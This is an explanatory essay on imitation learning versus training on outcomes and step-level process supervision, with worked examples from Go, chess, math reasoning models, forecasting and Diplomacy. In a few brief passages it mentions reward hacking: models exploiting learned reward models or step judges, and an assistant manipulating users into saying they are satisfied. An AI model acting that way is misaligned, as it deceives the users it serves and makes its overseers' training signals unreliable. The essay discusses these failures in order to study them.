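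Copying a weaker model can also make a strong one worse. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that direct imitation pulls the student toward its weaker teacher's level and damages abilities the student already has. It proposes teaching the student the difference between two weaker models, one of which is better at the desired skill. Another remedy is to ignore the teacher where it is likely to be wrong. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), confident but wrong labels do the most damage when the new cases differ from the ones the teacher learned on.

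### Errors that build up over long tasks

In a long task, an imitator's actions determine which situations it faces next. Good drivers rarely drift to the edge of the road, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to steer back. A network trained on these recordings may make a small error, end up in an unfamiliar position and then make a larger error.

Suppose a network has a 0.1% chance of an error at each step and fails at every step after its first error. In a 100-step task, it fails at about 4.9 steps on average. In a 200-step task, it fails at about 18.8, almost four times as many. If it could recover immediately from each error, it would fail at an average of only 0.1 steps in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one.

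Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the loss from plain copying can grow with the square of the task's length. A year later, Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner attempts the task, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. The training data then include the learner's mistakes and how to correct them. This takes more of the expert's time than recording ordinary work, and letting a half-trained network drive a car may be dangerous.

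More recent theory is more favorable to plain copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, compare upper limits on how far the imitator falls short of the expert, leaving out constant factors. In these limits, H is the number of steps, R is the maximum total reward for a task, and n is the number of demonstrations. N is the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) that the learner considers, and μ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert then takes over.

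| Method | Upper limit on the shortfall | If each step is worth up to 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copying, older analysis | R·H·log(N)/n | Grows with H² |
| DAgger | μ·H·log(N)/n | Grows with H if errors are cheap to correct |
| Plain copying, new analysis | R·log(N)/n | Grows with H |

The new limit is easiest to understand when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Suppose a policy departs from the expert's at some point in 2% of tasks. The chance that it matches the expert throughout 1,000 demonstrations is 0.98 to the power 1,000, or about two in a billion. Even if the learner considers a million policies, it is very unlikely that any policy this bad fits all the demonstrations. The learner's policy therefore almost certainly departs from the expert's in fewer than 2% of tasks. It can lose at most R on each of those tasks, so the limit doesn't depend on the number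 of steps.

The loss in the driving example grew so fast because the example used the same error rate per step for both lengths. Longer demonstrations give more chances to catch a bad policy, so the error rate per step should fall with length.

The new limit holds only if the learner can represent the expert's policy, trains with a logarithmic penalty, as language models already do, and applies one policy throughout the task. Representing the expert's policy may be impossible if the expert sees things that the learner doesn't. If the learner has to learn a separate rule for every step, the limit again grows with the square of the task's length. This can also happen when the expert acts partly at random.

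Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With rewards scaled for task length, the imitator's shortfall did not grow as the task got longer. Results for generating text were similar but less clear. Foster and colleagues still think that asking the expert often helps in practice, for reasons that current theory describes poorly. Asking is also easy when the expert is another model. DeepSeek uses much the same idea as DAgger when its final model generates answers and learns from its specialist models' probabilities for each token.

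### Can imitation copy the ability to learn?

Zhang and colleagues' chess models stopped improving at a rating of about 1500, whereas a person at that level could keep improving. Could a network learn to keep improving by imitating someone who does?

We could test this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose we stop its training at a rating of 2500, grandmaster level, and keep a record of how it played at every stage up to that point. We train a language model on the whole record and then freeze its weights. The model should easily copy the player rated 2500, but people disagree about whether it could continue the improvement and play at 3500, as AlphaZero would after millions more games.

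In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) expects such attempts to fail. A system like AlphaZero improves because each round of training changes its weights, and later changes build on earlier ones. The imitator's weights are fixed, so it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of such changes in the temporary calculations it makes while running. Byrnes accepts that a perfect imitator with unlimited computing power could do this. But he thinks that in practice the only way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to carry them out, and the improvement then comes from those steps and not from imitation.

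He applies the same argument to people. In his view, a language model can imitate someone before or after a month of studying a new field, but not the years of learning it takes people to build a field that isn't in the training data. He predicts that a model trained only on text from before linear algebra existed couldn't develop the subject further, even with several linear algebra textbooks in its context window (the text it can process at once). Each concept depends on earlier ones, and the model has to interpret the books again for every token it writes, using a fixed number of layers.

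Critics reply that the model can write notes to itself and use the result of one calculation in the next, which removes the limit on how many steps it can do in sequence. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to write explanations that it can use later. Byrnes answers that these notes only add to the textbook, and that a model that can't understand the textbook won't understand the notes either. Other critics accept his point about current language models but attribute the problem to their architecture, since a network with a different kind of memory might be able to imitate learning. One critic agrees that today's methods would fail the AlphaZero test, but expects a better imitator to pass if it could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero did.

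The main experimental evidence against Byrnes is in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), by Laskin and colleagues. They recorded reinforcement learning programs as they improved at many different tasks, then trained a network to predict each program's next action from its history so far. Because the programs kept improving, the network had to choose actions a little better than those in the history to predict accurately. On new tasks, the network improved through trial and error while its weights stayed fixed, and it needed fewer attempts than the programs it had imitated.

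The tasks are still small. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) uses simple choice problems, small mazes and simulated robot arms. In one maze, the network has to find a hidden goal on a grid of 81 squares, after training on about nine-tenths of the possible goals. It might succeed by learning to search the grid and return to whichever square gave a reward, which is a much narrower skill than a general ability to learn.

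Another obstacle is that the network has to remember its past attempts. When Ma and colleagues interrupted a choice problem halfway with 50 irrelevant steps, a network with a short context window lost its earlier experience and had to start exploring again. Their own network, which compresses old experience into a memory, handled interruptions of up to 200 steps after training on interruptions of 50. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) describes two problems with training. Collecting the data can take thousands of separate reinforcement learning runs, and the ability to learn from context can fade as training continues.

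Learning faster than the original program doesn't settle the dispute. Someone who watches a friend take an hour to find a video game boss's weak point can then beat the boss in minutes without having learned how to find weak points. Ma and colleagues say the original program's poor performance held their network back in a maze that also required finding a key.

Byrnes proposes a more direct test. Researchers would train the imitator only on the early part of a program's learning history, before the program reached its best performance, then let the imitator continue on the same task. If its score kept rising well above any in the training data, through strategies absent from that data, it would have copied some of the program's ability to learn. If its score leveled off near the best one in the data, it would have copied only the skill the program had already acquired.

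## What can training on outcomes reach that imitation cannot?

DeepMind trained the network design used in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, both on outcomes and by imitation, which allows an unusually clean comparison. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind also trained a second network to predict the moves in a large collection of amateur games.

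Before each move, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using its network to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. This search usually found a stronger move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the moves the search preferred and to predict the actual winner of each game. The improved network made the next search stronger. So AlphaGo Zero also learned by imitation, but it imitated the moves its own search preferred, and the rules of Go determined who had won. It played 4.9 million games in three days.

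| | Trained on human games | Self-play, 3 days | Self-play, 40 days (larger network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals' moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, yet the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours. A network can predict better and play worse because predicting a professional's move counts as correct even if the move was a mistake. Suppose professionals find the best move in 70% of positions. A perfect player would match them only 70% of the time, while an imitator that also predicted their typical mistakes could match them more often and play worse. Silver (2016) had already distinguished predicting moves from winning in the original AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves and then used reinforcement learning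 to pursue "the correct goal of winning games".

The second row of the table is closer to what matters in Go. Calling every game even would give an error of 0.25. Both networks had lower errors than that, and the one that had never seen a human game had the lower error of the two. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network predicted winners better, but their own table shows the opposite. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the human-trained network learned mainly from moves, and its training gave winners only a hundredth of the usual weight.

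After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero later beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. The result doesn't prove that the human games held Master back, since Master also used hand-designed features that AlphaGo Zero lacked. AlphaGo Zero's strength also depended heavily on search. Its rating was 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo.

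AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", a long capturing sequence, but AlphaGo Zero learned about them only late in training.

Go is unusually easy to learn from outcomes. A program can simulate the game perfectly and score it exactly, and every game has a winner, so even games between two players making random moves provide a training signal. A language model that fails every attempt at a hard math problem has no successful attempt to learn from.

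### Training with a verifier, step by step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. The developers took a pretrained language model, skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check.

For each problem, the model writes 16 attempts, each with some reasoning followed by a final answer. A program compares the answer with the correct one or, for a programming task, runs the code against a set of tests. Ignoring a second reward for using the right format, a correct attempt gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The method then compares each attempt's reward, r, with the rest of the group:

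advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If four of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. Two safeguards keep any single update from changing the model too much.

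DeepSeek updated the model 10,400 times, using 32 problems for each update and about 5.3 million attempts in all. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model also began to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

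R1-Zero's pretraining included a great deal of human mathematics, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch. The chess models that outplayed everyone in their training data show that R1-Zero's developers make too strong a claim when they argue that copying human reasoning caps a model's performance at the level of the examples. But R1-Zero did show that, after pretraining, a model can learn to reason well without being shown how.

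R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore first trained on thousands of readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language, though this reward slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit them.

### New ability or better reliability?

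R1-Zero's starting model solved 15.6% of the AIME problems on a typical attempt. If it could have solved most of the others within a hundred attempts, training mainly made it more reliable. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

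A problem the model solves only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of falling within 256 attempts.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead at small k, but their base models caught up and usually overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%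 while pass@256 steadily fell.

A small model trained to imitate R1's written solutions did better on this measure, staying well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger teacher can add new ways of reasoning, while training with a verifier mostly makes a model more reliable at using the ones it already has. But R1 had itself learned partly from outcomes, so this result doesn't show that the ability originally came from imitation.

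A base model can also reach a correct answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is also correct, and argues that training with a verifier does promote correct reasoning. Lucky guesses probably explain only part of the original result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard problems from a grade-school benchmark and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, but they read only a few solutions to competition problems. The same crossover appeared in programming, where it's nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

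Later work found more evidence that training makes existing abilities reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems for which a small model's most likely answer was correct only after training. The untrained model solved each within 64 attempts. Longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looked at tasks such as online shopping, where a model has to use tools over several turns. One Gemma 4 model was given 128 attempts at each shopping task, before and after training. Training raised the share of tasks it always solved from 0% to 26%, but also raised the share it never solved from 12% to 44%.

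In 36 of 42 pairings of models and benchmarks, the untrained model gained more from extra attempts by the researchers' measure. A model that is usually right the first time has less to gain from trying again, so the untrained model may not have solved more tasks in all 36. The researchers also turned off the trained models' extended reasoning, and the developers haven't fully disclosed how they trained these models, so the losses may not all come from reinforcement learning.

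### Evidence that outcomes can build new procedures

It is hard to tell whether an ordinary language model's solution was already in its training data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language with known rules. The model had to reduce a string of letters to a single symbol, and it was rewarded only for reaching the right one. On harder problems, applying the rules one at a time would take more text than the model was allowed to write, so it needed shortcuts.

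During training, the model learned to combine several rules into a single step. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so a model can learn to turn "bae" directly into "a". After training, the model reliably solved problems within 16 attempts that its starting version had rarely or never solved in 1,024. The starting version had solved none of the problems on the two hardest levels. Training produced a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits.

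They also trained a copy of the model to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first, then stopped improving. Suppose a bad step appears in three of four successful attempts and in 11 of 12 failures. Copying the successes teaches the model to take that step, while comparing them with the failures makes the step less likely because it's more common among the failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that the imitator tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid.

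Outcome training still needs an occasional success to work with. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught small models two operations on five-digit numbers, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. The models could do each almost perfectly. Qu then used reinforcement learning to train them on problems that combined the two. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were typical:

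| What the model had learned beforehand | Correct before reinforcement learning | Correct afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Both operations separately | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% |

Knowing both parts didn't help a model until it sometimes combined them. One Gemma model seemed to be an exception, because it had solved none of the test problems before training but reached 48% afterward. Qu found that it had occasionally solved six of the 2,000 training problems, which was apparently enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning extended a skill from two-part problems to longer ones only if the model had first seen some two-part examples.

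These findings are compatible because the effect of outcome training depends on how often the model already solves a problem. If it succeeds fairly often, training mostly makes it more reliable. If it succeeds very rarely, training may develop a procedure that the model could not practically use before. If it never succeeds, training has no effect.

Better reliability can also look like new ability. Suppose a proof needs 50 correct steps in a row and a model gets each step right 70% of the time. The model can complete the proof, but only about once in 56 million attempts, so in practice no one would see it succeed. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, it will succeed about once in 13 attempts.

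*OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved individual mathematical skills but left accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. Models have become much better at mathematics since then.

### Where mathematics stands in late 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in 11. *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with proofs a computer could check.

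In November, mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the proof-checking language Lean has verified the main result.

Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models can't have copied a person's solution. But we can't tell from this how much outcome training contributed. The facts above cover what the models produced and how people checked it, but not the training recipe for OpenAI's model or how much computing it used on each problem.

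Training with verifiers probably played a large part, since published recipes for reasoning models rely on it heavily and a proof checker provides an unusually trustworthy reward. DeepMind has documented one such system, AlphaProof, which learned by trying to prove statements in Lean. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But the newer models probably also benefited from better pretraining, more computing time per problem and existing techniques from many fields. An imitator can sometimes combine techniques that different people know, too.

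### Forecasting, where a model can learn from either label

Forecasting allows a more direct comparison, because one question can supply both kinds of label. A forecasting site records the probability the crowd gave an event and, later, whether the event happened. A model can learn from either.

Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time but the crowd says 60%. A model that copies the crowd will say 60% and have a squared error of 0.01. A model that learns from results sees only a yes or a no each time. If it estimates the probability from n such questions, its average squared error is

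0.7 × 0.3 / n.

It therefore needs more than 21 questions to beat the copy, and would need more than 525 if the crowd were off by only two percentage points. As in Dawes's comparisons, training on real outcomes works better than imitation only when there are enough of them.

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 110,000 questions, most of them generated automatically. Averaging seven of its forecasts for each question gave a Brier score of 0.193. These averaged forecasts were about as accurate as those of OpenAI's much larger o1, and better calibrated.

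They had to change the training method used for mathematics by leaving out the step that divides by the standard deviation. Sixteen forecasts of the same event may differ by only a few percentage points, so that division would turn trivial differences into large updates. A deeper problem is that all 16 forecasts are graded against a single result, which may have been a fluke. When an unlikely event happens, training rewards whichever forecast gave it the highest probability, however poor the reasoning.

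*Future-as-Label* (Turtel and colleagues, 2026) reported that training on outcomes improved the Brier score of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters by 27%. After training, the model also beat a Qwen model seven times its size. These results show that models can learn from how events turn out. Showing that training on outcomes works better than imitating the crowd would also require training an otherwise identical model on the crowd's forecasts.

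Halawi and colleagues used both outcomes and the crowd's judgment in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). They trained on forecasts that had turned out closer to the truth than the crowd's, but threw out any that differed from the crowd's by more than 15 percentage points. Without that limit, selecting by result would have favored overconfident forecasts, since the most extreme forecast on the right side always scores best.

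In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting site. On questions from May to August, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. The bots have caught up, but the comparison doesn't show which kind of training was responsible. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's results, a tie with professionals could also come from very good imitation.

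### Diplomacy, where ignoring people backfires

Self-play worked in Go partly because Go has two players and one's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, a perfect strategy does well against any opponent, even one with an unfamiliar style. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe, and none can do well without help from others. A good move therefore depends on what the other players expect, much as the safe side of the road depends on where everyone else drives.

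In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy without messages, entirely through self-play. It became very strong in a two-player variant. In the full game, it learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but its style didn't fit with agents that had learned from human games.

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a new agent, Diplodocus, to win without straying too far from human play. They first trained a network to imitate people. When choosing a move, the agent then weighed the imitator's probability against the move's expected value:

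probability of a move ∝ (probability that a person would play it) × e^(value / λ).

Suppose people play move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is worth one point more. With λ = 1, the agent plays B about 23% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it plays B almost always. The larger λ is, the more closely the agent imitates people instead of pursuing points. The agent uses the same formula to predict the other players, so λ affects those predictions too.

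The researchers tested their agents in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than any other participant who played more than two games. DORA also played and finished far behind both.

DORA's weakness in Diplomacy came from training on the wrong outcomes, not from outcome training itself. It learned to win against copies of itself, which is a different task from winning against people. Data on human behavior helped because the agent would be playing against people. The same concern applies to any system whose success depends on how people respond, such as one that negotiates contracts.

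### What outcome training needs

The successes in Go and mathematics relied on a check that was easy to run and correct. Correctness matters most when success is rare. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and the check wrongly accepts 2% of its failures. About two-thirds of the rewarded attempts will then be wrong, so training will mostly reinforce mistakes, even before the model learns to exploit the check. If the model were right half the time, only about 2% of the attempts accepted by the same check would be wrong.

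The model also has to make a great many attempts, as both AlphaGo Zero and R1-Zero did. This is easy if a computer can restart the task at any time. It's harder for an agent that uses live websites because the same page may have a new layout or a pop-up the next time, as Sang and colleagues point out. It's even harder when each attempt uses up money or laboratory time, or burdens a patient.

Finally, training on outcomes works only if some early attempts succeed. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about one in 63 groups of 16 attempts will contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the other groups.

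Imitation can supply those first successes, as it did for Verma's search agent. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a model solved only after many attempts or failed to solve in 256 tries. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems, then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

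The foundation's grader could start learning from outcomes right away, since even a guess about whether a project will succeed is often right. It could also judge the same past proposal any number of times. But as with forecasts, every attempt would be scored against one project's result, which depended partly on luck. A few thousand funded projects would provide a few thousand results, and more computing couldn't add to them.

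## Is it better to reward correct steps or correct answers?

The foundation has to wait years for each project's result, but it could judge the steps of a review straight away. Whether judging the steps is worth the effort depends on who or what judges them, and on whether the goal is sound reasoning or only right answers.

### The case for supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organization Ought made the best-known case for this approach in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022). They start by noting that people often trust work before seeing any results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. An AI system could earn trust in the same way if its builders split a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, then trained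 it on human demonstrations and feedback for each. For example, if the long task is to find out whether iron supplements would help someone, one short task is to check whether a study was a randomized trial.

Supporters of process supervision expect two benefits. First, it can work where outcomes are unavailable, as in government policy or forecasts that look decades ahead. They fear that without it, AI will improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos. Second, it gives the system no outcome measure to game, though the system might still learn to game whoever judges its steps.

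Stuhlmüller and Byun argue for process-based systems, but they admit that the historical precedents favor end-to-end training, which adjusts every part of a system to improve the final result. In computer vision and language processing, networks trained this way replaced systems that people had carefully structured. The two also concede that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any single metric. They hope a process-based system could preserve its structure by having one part review proposed changes and reject any that left a component without a clear role.

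Some readers of the essay doubted that a company under pressure to improve its results would install such a reviewer. One thought modular systems were more likely to survive by being cheap, since many robots could share the same vision network. Others doubted that modular systems are safer, because thousands of lines of hand-written code can be harder to predict than a network trained for one known goal in one known environment. They thought people's limited time might be better spent on defining the goal.

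Another objection was that for many tasks nobody knows the right process, and prescribing one could stop a model from finding a better one. AlphaGo Zero, for example, came to prefer moves that professionals had not considered, and a professional grading each move might have marked them down.

### How a process reward model works

Imagine that the foundation's panel funded 16 of 64 proposals, and a language model has to give the percentage. It writes:

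1. The panel funded 16/64 of the proposals.
2. Cancel the 6 in the top and the bottom, which leaves 1/4.
3. 1/4 is 25%.

The answer is right, but step 2 is nonsense. A reward for the final answer would still reinforce the trick used in that step. If the panel had funded 26 of 64, the same trick would give 2/4, or 50%, when the true figure is about 41%.

A process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct, based on the problem and the steps so far. To build one, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had a language model write solutions with one step per line. People marked the steps of each solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as a valid step that was a poor idea. The researchers then trained another language model to predict each step's mark.

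To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities for its steps. The three steps above might get 0.98, 0.05 and 0.90, for a score of 0.04. A solution that divided the top and bottom by 16 instead might get 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97, for a score of 0.92. An outcome reward model could easily rate both solutions highly, because both end in 25%. Multiplying penalizes long solutions. If every step gets 0.98, a five-step solution scores 0.90 and a 20-step solution scores 0.67. They also tried using the lowest probability of any step, but multiplying worked best.

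Developers can use these scores to choose the best of many solutions, which leaves the model that wrote them unchanged. They can also use them as rewards in reinforcement learning. Step rewards can help with problems the model can't solve yet. If one attempt gets four of its five steps right and another gets only one right, a step reward can favor the first even though both end in a wrong answer, while the answer check used for R1-Zero would give both zero.

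### Wrong answers and wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of rewarding steps and rewarding answers on language tasks in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and counted how often the final answer was wrong. They also had people read 200 solutions with correct answers from each trained model to see how many contained a wrong step.

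For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions and then chose one, either by majority vote or with a reward model.

| What the model trained on | How it chose | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| People's worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
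| People's worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| People's worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Worked solutions, then rewards from the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Worked solutions, then rewards from the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The models in the first two rows get about the same number of answers right, but the one rewarded for answers more often uses faulty reasoning to reach them. Out of 1,000 problems, it would get 765 right, about 151 of them with faulty reasoning. The model trained on worked solutions would get 777 right, about 89 of them with faulty reasoning. These figures are rough because the human raters often disagreed. The 19.8% for the model rewarded for answers would be 7.9% if a solution counted as faulty only when both raters found an error, and 31.7% if one rater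 was enough.

Uesato and colleagues count training on worked solutions as process supervision because the model learns people's steps, but it is also plain imitation. The last four rows test step labels more fairly, since each pair differs only in whether the reward model learned from steps or from answers. The differences within each pair are tiny and go in both directions. So most of the improvement in reasoning came from imitating people and from using any reward model at all. Even a model given only five worked solutions, all in its prompt, got down to 5.5% faulty reasoning when rewarded by an outcome reward model.

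The outcome reward model did so well because it had more or less learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for the network than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other fields a bad step can improve the reported outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into saying they are satisfied.

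Rewarding answers also needed much less labeling. An answer in GSM8K takes one to four tokens, while a worked solution takes hundreds.

### Choosing among solutions to harder problems

About six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clear advantage for step labels. They used versions of GPT-4 on MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K, and collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. To make the best use of the labelers' time, they mostly chose solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, since the reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each.

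The system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems when the process reward model chose among many solutions to each one. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. The pattern was similar on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each question. The system got 72.9% right with the process reward model, 63.8% with the outcome reward model and 61.3% with a majority vote.

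Those two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with much smaller models. They trained several reward models on the same solutions and changed only the labels, which came from either the large process reward model or a check of the final answer. The models trained on step labels did better at every data set size.

Lightman and colleagues think step labels did better because they show where a solution went wrong. When 90% of attempts at a hard problem fail, learning that one more has failed provides only 0.15 bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Learning which of ten equally likely steps contained the first mistake adds another 3.3 bits.

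The amount of labeling probably helps explain why this result differs from DeepMind's. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had step labels for 1,560 solutions, about a fiftieth as many as Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. In the OpenAI experiments, too, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and the advantage appeared as the number of step labels grew. OpenAI's harder problems probably also mattered, since most solutions to the GSM8K problems DeepMind used have only a few steps where a mistake could be.

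Lightman and colleagues did not use their reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their result therefore shows that a reward model trained on step labels is better at evaluating finished solutions than one trained on final-answer labels. Using a reward model for training is a harder test, because the model being trained can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

### Who or what labels the steps?

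What counts as a correct step depends on where the step labels come from. Here is how the canceled 6s would fare under four kinds of label.

| Source of the label | Label for step 2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A human judge | Wrong | Canceling digits isn't a valid operation |
| The chance of reaching the right answer from there | Nearly 100% | 1/4 leads easily to 25% |
| A program that compares values | Correct | 16/64 does equal 1/4 |
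| A proof checker that requires a rule for each step | Wrong | No rule allows it |

Human labels are expensive and imperfect. OpenAI accepted labelers who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of screening questions. DeepMind threw out about a fifth of its data because problems were ambiguous or labelers disagreed too much. Like Goldberg's formulas, a process reward model trained on these labels will keep any misconception the labelers share.

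To avoid the expense of human labels, many researchers label a step with its chance of leading to a correct answer, which they estimate by having a language model continue from it several times. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step's label is 75%. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) contrasts these percentages with human labels, which are either 0 or 1. *AutoPSV* (2024) describes a version that takes less computation, in which a model trained only on final answers estimates the chance of success after each step. A large enough drop in that estimate from one step to the next counts as an error.

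These labels are still a form of outcome supervision, because they come from checking only the final answer. They also depend on the model that writes the continuations, since a strong model may recover from a bad step and a weak one may fail after a good step.

The method also requires many extra attempts. Eight continuations from each of ten steps add up to 80 for a single solution. Computers can do this quickly for text, but *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that robots can't return to the same situation at will to try again. The same is true of most actions in a laboratory or a business.

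A formal check can be more trustworthy than either. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checking each step against the declared types of an operation's inputs and outputs, which needs no step labels or learned judge. But a formal check covers only what someone has expressed formally. It could catch a function that returns text where the next step needs a number, but it could not help the foundation spot a badly chosen control group.

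Researchers have also trained process reward models, which check each step, for science and medicine. *BioPRM* (2026) describes one that judges every step of a biology protocol and the protocol as a whole. These models don't always transfer well, even within mathematics. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing ones typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that ordinary language models prompted to criticize each step did better.

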